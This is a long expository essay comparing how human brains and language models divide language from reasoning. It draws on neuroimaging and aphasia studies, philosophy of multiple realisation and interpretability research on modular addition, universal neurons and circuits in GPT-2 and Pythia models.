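Computer code is a good test because, like language, it has words, a syntax and statements nested inside one another. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 people who read programs in Python and 19 who read programs in ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. The participants predicted what each program would do. They also solved problems that described the same operations in ordinary sentences, so that the researchers could separate reading the code from working out the answer.

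The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the matched sentences, while the language network responded more strongly to the sentences. The language network also responded more to Python than to non-words, but not to ScratchJr. To test whether English words in the Python programs caused this response, the researchers replaced the names in half of the programs with Japanese ones. This made no difference, even for participants who knew no Japanese. The small response to Python remains unexplained, but code does not engage the language network the way sentences do.

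Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, tested logical reasoning, where the case for a role of language had seemed strongest. They scanned 29 adults, with at least 17 doing each task. In the induction task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to find the rule. The language network responded slightly more when participants looked for a rule than when they applied one they had been told, but the difference between its responses to sentences and to non-words was over four times as large.

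In the deduction task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The language network responded strongly, as expected, since they had to read the premises. To separate reading from deduction, Kean and colleagues compared easy and hard inferences in similar sentences. An easy one goes from "if the block is large, it is blue" and "the block is large" to "the block is blue". A hard one goes from the same first premise and "the block is not blue" to "the block is not large". Participants found the hard inferences more difficult, but the language network responded no more strongly to them.

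In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. All three had extensive damage to the left hemisphere and could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". On 100 such spoken sentences, where guessing would give about 50 correct answers, they scored 49, 32 and 38. Subtraction also depends on which item comes first, yet on 40 problems such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 they scored 40, 35 and 37. They also solved most problems with brackets, and each made only one to four errors from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right.

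All three men still understood many single words, so these results concern grammar more than language as a whole. Two had trouble with spoken or written number words but not with digits, so they were probably not calculating in words.

Varley and colleagues offered two interpretations. Grammar and mathematics might have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they might share one that the injury had cut off from language but not from mathematics. The patients' scores fit both interpretations, but imaging favours separate mechanisms. Studies cited by Kean and colleagues find that the brain carries out demanding grammatical computations within the language network itself, which does not respond to arithmetic.

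Kean and colleagues tested logical reasoning in two men with severe aphasia. S.A., who had also taken part in the 2005 study, found 19 of 25 rules in the induction task, and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from healthy people of the same age. Both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age on a standard test of completing patterns of shapes. S.A.'s injury was more than thirty years old, so his brain may have reorganised. G.S. had his stroke only about two years before testing, so reorganisation is a less likely explanation for his results.

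These patients provide only half of a double dissociation, which leaves open the possibility that grammar is harder than reasoning. That is hard to believe of people who fail on "The diver splashed the dolphin" and excel at abstract puzzles. For the other half, Kean and colleagues cite work linking damage in the multiple demand network to lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This would complete the double dissociation only if those patients' language was preserved.

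Results from larger groups of patients are less clear-cut. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) describe people with aphasia who did poorly on a similar test of visual patterns. These patients had more trouble with items that required them to relate several features than with items they could solve by eye, which counts against a general decline. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) note that in earlier groups, the patients with the most severe aphasia also had the most severe problems with numbers.

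Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas for other abilities, so one stroke often damages both. Two abilities can therefore decline together without sharing a part, whereas a person who reasons well with almost no grammar shows directly that reasoning is possible without it. The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on a few rare patients and therefore on Caramazza's assumption. It also leaves open whether language ordinarily helps people reason. The patients show what an adult brain can do without most of its language, but they don't show how children learn to reason.

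### The dispute about the language network

Hanna and colleagues report that Murphy and Woolnough rejected the standard picture in 2024, arguing that it relies too heavily on the selective responses seen in fMRI. Because fMRI responds slowly, it could miss a brief contribution from the language network to reasoning. Kean and colleagues do not rule out such a contribution, and suggest that recordings from electrodes inside the skull might detect it. Evidence from patients with aphasia answers part of the objection, since it does not depend on the timing of a scan. But it shows only that reasoning can proceed without the language network, so the network might still make a brief, inessential contribution.

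Forkel and Hagoort, also in 2024, questioned whether it makes sense to separate formal from functional language use. In conversation the two always occur together, because a listener has to parse a sentence, work out what the speaker wants and draw on knowledge of the world. Kean and colleagues accept that the networks interact constantly but argue that they can still be distinct. The language network need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense to be distinct from the others. Words may also help people think without being the medium of thought, by storing intermediate results outside the calculation as a diagram does.

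The disagreement is partly about where the language network ends. *The Extended Language Network* examines other areas that respond to language, though nobody yet understands what they contribute. If some of these areas also support reasoning, the core language network could remain highly selective for language even though language processing as a whole overlaps with reasoning.

Some researchers still support a closer link between language and thought. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* that linguistic factors are critically involved in conscious thinking. They gave native users of Japanese Sign Language picture puzzles that called for different kinds of reasoning, and compared their brain activity during the puzzles with their activity during signed stories. Using sign language avoids equating language with speech or text.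 But shared activity would not show that the reasoning depended on language, for the same reasons that reverse inference is risky.

### More than one network for reasoning

The best-supported finding about how the human brain divides its work is that language is separate from several kinds of reasoning. Both brain imaging and studies of people with brain damage support this. The evidence for divisions within reasoning is weaker.

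Theory of mind is the best established of them. Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, located its network by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about false physical states. Both kinds of story describe a mismatch with reality, so comparing them isolates thinking about minds better than a comparison with ordinary descriptions would. Brain damage also provides evidence, at least for theory of mind's independence from language. Fedorenko and Varley's *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016) reports that people with almost no language can still think about another person's thoughts.

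The case for a separate intuitive physics network is weaker. *Shaping the physical world to our ends* (2025) found that reasoning about physical objects engaged an area in the left inferior parietal lobe, while a test of fluid reasoning activated no part of either inferior parietal lobe. Kean and colleagues likewise treat intuitive physics as distinct from the multiple demand network. In 2020, however, Ivanova and colleagues cited physical inference as something the multiple demand network broadly supports, just as it supports reading code. Hope Kean and Evelina Fedorenko worked on both papers, so researchers appear to be still revising the boundary between the two networks.

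Han and colleagues, like many others, assign both mathematical and logical reasoning to the multiple demand network. But in the scans by Kean and colleagues, induction engaged this network strongly, while harder deductions engaged it no more than easy ones and engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. Nobody yet knows whether this is because deduction has a different subject matter or because it requires different mental operations. The patients did not take the deduction task, which used sentences, so they provide little evidence on this question.

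A language model organised like the brain should use much the same components for arithmetic and deduction if the older grouping is right, but different ones if the newer findings are right.

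## Finding a reason why the organisation should carry over

Even a complete map of the human brain would not tell us how a language model is organised unless we had a reason to expect the same division in a system made of different material and trained differently. One tradition in philosophy holds that we should rarely expect this, because many mechanisms can produce the same ability. But some biologists and neuroscientists think that different systems tend to develop the same solution to a hard problem.

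### Multiple realisation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The nature of mental states* (1975) that pain is not a physical state of the brain. If it were, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all be in that physical state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Putnam granted that evolution might always arrive at one physical state for pain, but called this "an ambitious hypothesis". The theory that every mental state is a brain state is more ambitious still, because it would be false if just one mental state, such as hunger, were a different physical state in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that we could find such a case. In 1974 Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. Money, for example, can be coins, notes or entries in a bank's computer, so a law of economics need not match any law of physics.

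This argument is about physical details. Putnam thought similar behaviour does give us some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, meaning how a system's states lead to one another and to behaviour. But he added that some of this similarity comes from how we use words. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had had enough, so all thirsty animals must have that much in common. Similarly, every system that can add gets from two numbers to their sum, but it may do so by carrying digits, rounding or estimating.

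William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that people who argue for multiple realisation describe minds loosely and brains in fine detail. People and octopuses share hunger only if hunger is described loosely, and their brains may also be alike if described just as loosely. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely compare the brains of different species, which would be of little use if each species' brain worked in its own way. Their first point applies to language models as well. "Both can reason" is a loose description of people and models, so it supports at most an equally loose claim that they are alike inside.

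Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set out a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things that do the same job are multiple realisers only if they differ in a way that affects how they do it, and by more than the ordinary variation within a kind. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. Two with slightly different handle lengths also fail because, although length matters, the difference is too small. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap would presumably pass.

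Many famous examples of multiple realisation fail this test. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. According to Godman's review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro don't count this as multiple realisation because the rewired auditory cortex did not end up working in a relevantly different way from visual cortex. It had even developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, which suggests that the input a brain area receives strongly affects its organisation.

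Polger and Shapiro concluded that the evidence for widespread multiple realisation, including from artificial intelligence, was much weaker than most philosophers supposed. They wrote before any machine could both converse and reason well. Language models are now a test case for multiple realisation, but their abilities alone cannot settle the question.

### Convergent evolution

Convergent evolution is the main evidence that a shared problem can produce a shared organisation. *Why birds are smart* (2024) defines it as two species independently evolving a similar feature under similar pressures, when their last common ancestor lacked it. For example, bats and whales both evolved echolocation. Putnam's example was the octopus eye, which closely resembles a mammal's although it evolved from different kinds of cells.

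Research on bird brains shows how much the ancestor matters here. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, which has six layers. Birds have no neocortex, and the corresponding part of their brain consists of ball-like clusters of cells. Polger and Shapiro argued in *Bird Brains* (2017) that this probably isn't multiple realisation, although it looks like it. The nerve cells involved in hearing have similar shapes and connections in birds and mammals, and they thought the cells and circuits matter more than the layout. They also cited evidence that both groups had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor.

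If both groups inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, the similarity would tell us little about whether hearing requires them. Newer evidence counts against inheritance. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits were very similar, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions of the embryo, and they consisted of different types of cell. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved them independently. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021) also identifies an area of the bird forebrain that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex but does not share its ancestry.

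This is good evidence that a problem can shape circuits, but birds and mammals did not evolve theirs entirely independently. They share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions, and their inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, come from a common ancestor. The octopus, a more distant relative, can solve puzzles and unscrew jars, yet according to Quanta Magazine its cognitive structures look nothing like ours, apart from being made of neurons. A transformer has even less in common with a human brain than an octopus brain does, so the bird studies are a weak basis for predicting how a transformer is organised.

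### The contravariance principle

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have proposed the contravariance principle, a general account of when to expect convergence. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They define one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second.

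Addition is a simple example of this. A network could add single digits by memorising a table of 100 sums. For numbers of up to two digits, the table would need 10,000 entries, which is still feasible. For numbers of up to ten digits, it would need 10²⁰, which is too many to memorise, so only systems with some general procedure can do the task. Fewer solutions work at this point, and those that do have more in common.

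Two systems that can both add may still do it differently. One might add from right to left and carry as it goes, while another adds from left to right and goes back to correct earlier digits. A small set of solutions can also contain very different ones. There are infinitely many numbers from −2 to 2, but if we also require that the number's square be 4, only −2 and 2 remain, and they are as far apart as any two numbers in the original range. Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, since extra requirements can never add solutions. We need experiments to find out whether the remaining solutions resemble one another, and later sections look at networks that converge and networks that don't.

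Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for networks with similar layered designs that do the same task. They distinguish two ways a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In weak alignment, the activity of each unit in one layer equals a weighted sum of the activities in the other, plus a constant. In strong alignment, the units match one to one, apart from their scale.

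Their first theorem shows that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, at least among the units that the task uses. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line, so its response has a kink at the threshold. Weighted sums cannot move a kink, so if the units of two networks had their kinks in different places, the next layers could not match. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number that any network of that design needs to do the task. The proportion of units that match is then at least m/d, so a harder task, which requires more units, guarantees a closer match. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 800, at least 80% have a counterpart in the other network.

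The second theorem concerns minimal networks, in which no layer has redundant units. If two such networks match at their final layer, they also match at their earlier layers, with rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. Similar results hold for transformers, where the matching units are inside the feed-forward blocks and attention heads rather than in the residual stream.

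Nobody knows whether brains or language models are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are, because redundant cells would waste energy. They also argue that language models use much of their capacity, since larger ones keep getting better at predicting text. But some children develop close to normal abilities after losing a hemisphere, which suggests that a whole brain has far more units than it needs. If half of them were enough, the guaranteed match would be at most 50%.

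The principle also becomes weaker when the two systems are not really solving the same problem. This can happen in at least three ways:

- **The inputs differ.** Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, discusses networks that classify photographs as well as people do but can mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Such networks may rely on features that are useful for classifying images but invisible to us.
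- **The costs differ.** People can hold only a few digits in mind, so they do long multiplication in small steps on paper. A transformer can attend to every digit of the problem at once.
- **The abilities match only in part.** GPT-3 was good at adding two-digit numbers but usually failed with five-digit ones. People can add both, so their methods have to meet a requirement that GPT-3's did not.

All three apply to brains and language models to some degree. The theorems are about networks that do the same task, whereas a language model learns to predict text and a brain has to keep a person alive. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related proposal, even networks trained on different tasks should resemble each other somewhat, though less than networks trained on the same task.

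Cao and Yamins expect successful systems to be alike in ways that matter to the task, much as the fins of unrelated animals are alike in ways that matter for swimming. To conclude from this that a language model keeps language separate from reasoning, we would also need to know that the separation helps with the model's task.

### The interference argument

Reducing interference is the best candidate for how the organisation might help. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Robert French reviewed it in 1999.

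A single connection can illustrate the cause. Suppose arithmetic and grammar both use it, but arithmetic works best when its strength is 2 and grammar when its strength is 5. A network that learns arithmetic and then grammar ends up with a strength of 5, which is bad for arithmetic. If it is trained on both together, the strength settles at around 3.5, which suits neither. Giving each task its own connection removes the conflict. Language models mostly train on a mixture of texts, so compromise is probably a bigger problem for them than outright forgetting.

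Han and colleagues argue that interference also arises when a network uses what it has learned. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, while parsing the sentence. If these computations shared neurons, they could corrupt one another.

However, sharing neurons does not always cause this. Suppose two units carry two numbers, a for arithmetic and b for grammar, with one unit carrying a + b and the other a − b. Half the sum of the two units gives a, and half the difference gives b, so later layers can recover both numbers although neither unit is specialised. The problem comes from the threshold, which stops a unit from outputting negative numbers. If a is 1 and b is −3, the units receive −2 and 4 but output 0 and 4. Later layers then get 2 for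 a instead of 1, so grammar has corrupted the arithmetic. A unit carrying only a would have output the correct value.

So interference gives a transformer a reason to develop specialised parts, one that depends on learning and computation rather than biology. But we can't predict from interference alone where the divisions should fall. Two tasks that need the same connection strengths gain from sharing them, because learning one also improves the other. Adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words may be like this. To predict a division between language and reasoning, we would have to show that the two conflict more than they help each other. Han and colleagues suggest that interference may be enough to produce the division, but they infer this from finding the division in both brains and models. A direct test would be to train networks on pairs of tasks that conflict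 to different degrees and check whether the tasks in the more conflicting pairs end up further apart in the network.

### Costs that only brains pay

Other explanations of the brain's organisation give us no reason to expect the same in a transformer. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it can save energy by keeping only a small proportion of its cells active at any time. Using a different set of cells for each kind of task is one way to do this. Han and colleagues note that nothing in a language model's training objective penalises having many active neurons.

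The advantage of keeping connections short helps explain why a specialised group of brain cells sits together in a region that shows up on a scan. A transformer's neurons have no comparable positions. Shuffling the neurons within a feed-forward block, along with their connections, would not change what the model does. So even if a model has neurons specialised for arithmetic, we should not expect to find them side by side.

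If researchers found specialised parts in a transformer, this would show that a network can develop them without having to save energy. Saving energy could still have been important in the brain, because the same organisation can have different causes in different systems. Keynes called this problem a plurality of generators.

### Human text as a common cause

Han and colleagues stress that training shapes a language model completely differently from how evolution and experience shape a brain. But models and brains are not independent, because human brains produced most of the text that models learn from. A resemblance might therefore be copied, much as birds and mammals might have inherited similar circuits from a common ancestor.

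Text could pass on human organisation in several ways. Textbooks on mathematics and novels about people's motives use different words and styles, and this alone might lead a model to use different neurons for the two subjects. A model that carries digits when it adds may have learned to do so from the worked examples of thousands of people. It is harder to see how text could reveal that the people who wrote it used different brain regions for grammar and arithmetic, so copying is a more obvious explanation for some resemblances than for others. A model's input also matters. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, found that merely instructing a model to focus on one domain, such as social matters, could make its activity more like that of the corresponding brain regions.

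Copying is as good a reason as convergence to expect a language model's organisation to resemble ours. But a resemblance that comes from copying is no evidence that intelligent systems in general need separate parts.

Several experiments could help tell the two apart:

| Experiment | Result if the division is copied | Result if the tasks produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a network on similar tasks without any human text | No division | A division |
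| Follow one model throughout its training | The division appears once the model can tell the topics apart | The division appears once the model can solve the problems |
| Rewrite problems of different kinds in the same vocabulary | The division weakens | The division remains |
| Make the tasks conflict more, without changing the topics | No change | A sharper division |

The first would be the most convincing, but it is harder to do for language than for games, where a program can learn by playing against itself. Han and colleagues provide a hint about the second. GPT-2, an early model that could not do their reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the different kinds of reasoning. This fits the idea that the finer divisions come with the ability to reason. But GPT-2 is also much smaller than the models that could do the tasks, so following a single model through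 its training would be a better test.

Biologists also recognise common descent by shared features that serve no purpose. All vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and it helps none of them. The octopus evolved its eye separately and has no blind spot. By the same logic, if a model shared some useless quirk of human thinking, we would suspect copying. This test is less reliable for language models, because they learn to predict what people write, and human quirks help them do so.

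### Questions for any proposed reason

Anyone who argues that a model should be organised like the brain can be asked:

- What exactly should carry over: a division into specialised parts, or the same mechanism? Interference could explain the first without saying anything about the second.
- Does the reason apply to the model? Saving energy does not, unless its designers add a cost for activity.
- Do the brain and the model face the same problem, with similar inputs, similar limits and the same range of success?
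- What other solutions would work, and what rules them out?
- Does the reason predict where the divisions fall, or only that there will be some?
- Could the model have picked up the organisation from human text, and would that matter for the conclusion?
- What result inside the model would show that the reason is wrong?

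## Checking how often networks with the same ability share a mechanism

Researchers can estimate how often networks with the same ability share a mechanism by training one design dozens of times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting connection strengths, and then comparing how the networks that learned the task work internally. Comparing one brain with one language model can't provide such a rate, because they are only one pair. A new seed is among the smallest changes researchers can make, so if networks that differ only in their seed work differently, we should expect at least as much difference between a transformer and a brain.

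### The universality hypothesis

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) summarises three speculative claims about neural networks that Chris Olah and colleagues made in *Zoom In* (2020). The first is that the basic unit of analysis is the feature, a direction in a network's activity that represents a property of the input. The second is that connections between features form circuits. The third, called the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form in many different networks. Early evidence for it came from image networks, many of which develop curve detectors in their first layers.

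If the hypothesis is true, researchers could build a catalogue of circuits, much like a periodic table, and consult it whenever they study a new model. If it is false, studying one network by hand tells them little about the next, and they would do better to work on automated tools.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested two versions of universality on small networks that learn simple mathematics, where researchers can work out almost everything the network does. The strong version holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, while the weak version holds that networks share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

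### Adding on a clock face

The most studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer does this, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method the clock algorithm. For 10 + 3 it goes as follows:

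1. Place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart. This puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network stores each as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle: (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. Add the angles. 300° + 90° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The network has only coordinates to work with, so it uses the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. These give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°.
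3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

The rules in step 2 multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention heads can do this kind of multiplication.

Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12, which leaves only about 6° between neighbours. With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.994. Trained networks avoid this near-tie by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. On one of these circles, each number was 17 places, or about 104°, on from the previous number. Neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores well on all of them.

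### The pizza method

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer in which attention was constant, so it could not multiply the inputs in this way. It still learned to add perfectly. It placed the numbers on circles as before, but then took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is on the same line but much further out, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on it too, on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line at 30°. The circle can be divided like a pizza into 24 slices, with two opposite slices for each answer. To add two numbers, the network only has to find which slice contains their midpoint. This takes averages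 and absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily.

The method fails for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. Pairs that are nearly opposite are also difficult, because the score of the right answer shrinks as the two inputs get farther apart. The score is multiplied by about 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The clock method doesn't have this weakness, which makes it possible to tell the two methods apart.

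The score of the right answer depended on how far apart the inputs were in the network with constant attention, but not in the ordinary transformer. The pizza formula also accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues left that network only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%, so the circles compensated for inputs that the others handled poorly.

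The researchers then trained many networks with attention of different strengths. Strong attention led to the clock method and weak attention to the pizza method, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock method. So two networks could learn from the same data and both add perfectly, but use different methods because of one design setting.

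These two methods did not account for most of the networks. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### From addition to shuffling cards

Chughtai and colleagues looked at a wider family of tasks, based on mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement. Modular addition is another example, since moving a clock hand on by 10 hours and then by 3 has the same effect as moving it on by 1.

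They proposed a general algorithm. The network assigns each operation a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices of the two operations being combined, and finds the operation whose matrix matches the result. The clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Most groups have several possible families of matrices. For five cards, one family assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. This family is easy to learn but rules out only half of the answers. Another family uses 4 × 4 matrices and identifies the answer completely.

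Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in two kinds of network trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks on the five cards, changing only the random seed, the networks used different families of matrices and different numbers of them. They concluded that the evidence supported weak universality and counted against strong universality.

Even the support for weak universality soon came into question. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues analysed networks trained on the same kind of task and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset here is a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as all those that move the first card to third place. A network can identify the answer by working out enough of the cosets that contain it. Chughtai and colleagues had checked their account carefully, including with ablations,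 and Stander, Yu and colleagues also ran causal experiments. Because two competent teams disagree about what the mechanism is, it is hard to count how often networks share it.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, only one whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. That number is 10, though several others meet one of the two conditions.

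In the account by McCracken and colleagues, each circle provides a rough clue of this kind. Some neurons become active only when the answer falls within a certain stretch of the circle. Each circle has the numbers in a different order, so its stretches contain different selections of numbers, and only the right answer fits all the clues. They call such a stretch an approximate coset, which connects their account to the one for shuffled cards. They proved that the number of circles required grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and counts from trained networks matched this. In many designs with one to four layers, they could also replace the real neurons with idealised waves without making the network less accurate.

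Much of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They studied all the neurons that belong to one circle as a group, in networks that included those Zhong and colleagues had published. The first layer's activity formed the same flat disc in the supposed clock network as in the pizza network. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found the two designs almost indistinguishable. In their view, the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Another design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their coordinates first, developed a doughnut-shaped arrangement. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut.

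This strongly challenges the idea that small design changes produce quite different algorithms. But the proofs assume that each first-layer neuron's response to the two inputs follows simple waves, so it is less clear what they imply for the many accurate networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles.

Whether two networks add "in the same way" therefore depends on how closely we look:

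| What we compare | Do networks that have learned modular addition agree? |
| --- | --- |
| Their answers | Yes, because researchers select the accurate ones |
| Their overall strategy | Probably, if they use circles: they combine several rough clues |
| Their steps and internal geometry | Disputed, and partly a matter of design |
| Their choice of circles and their individual neurons | No, these vary with the seed |

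Any two networks will match if they are described loosely enough, and Bechtel and Mundale complained that comparisons of minds found agreement this way. The overall strategy is specific enough to exclude at least one rival, which is memorising all 3,481 sums of two numbers from 0 to 58. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks began by memorising the training examples and developed a general method only much later, so for a while a network could score perfectly on those examples without using the algorithm.

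The same choice of level arises when comparing people with language models. The claim that both add in the same way could mean that both combine an estimate of the sum with its final digit, or that both go through the same steps in the same order. Evidence for the first claim might not establish the second.

### Neurons that recur in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for agreement between single neurons in five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they searched the other four for the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens of text. They then subtracted a baseline, the correlation they got after randomly mixing a layer's neurons together, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

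In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%, compared with about 4% in the small one. Most of these neurons have a clear function. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current word, and some to medical text. One lowers the probability that the next token will be a number between 1700 and 2050, in practice a year.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal, and there is no principled way to choose one. It would be 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed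 the models' predictions substantially, whereas doing the same to the other neurons changed them little. That would mean that the predictions depend mostly on a few shared neurons. This is surprising, and it would be good to see it repeated with other kinds of ablation, since zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron.

A few per cent is a low base rate for networks that differ only in their seed, especially if hard tasks leave little room for different solutions, as the contravariance principle suggests. But matching single neurons can miss much of what networks share, because two networks can hold the same information without a close match between their units, as in the earlier example of units carrying a + b and a − b. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on image networks, in which separately trained networks shared much of their structure but divided it among their units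 differently.

### Circuits that change their parts but keep their algorithm

A circuit is a better place to look for a shared algorithm than a single neuron. The standard example is completing a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a good model predicts "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied how this works in Pythia, a family of language models released with snapshots from throughout their training. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name. Another set of heads lowers the score of the repeated name.

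The heads that do each job change during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance barely changed. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's success depended on each step of the algorithm, and these measurements stayed fairly stable throughout training. They were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the larger models' circuits had heads dedicated to spotting duplicates, and the smaller model's circuit did not.

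This is good evidence for a stable algorithm, but all the models belonged to one family and learned from the same data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. That warning applies to most of the abilities discussed in arguments about brains, such as logical reasoning, which are much harder than choosing between two names.

Later work found that networks with the same design, training data and task can still differ in how many attention heads they rely on. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten training runs of the same Pythia model that differed only in their seed. All ten chose the right name at least 91% of the time. In two runs, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five. The best single head carried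 the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

Circuits made of different parts can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits had looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search method had apparently been selecting from several equally good sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms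 in those models.

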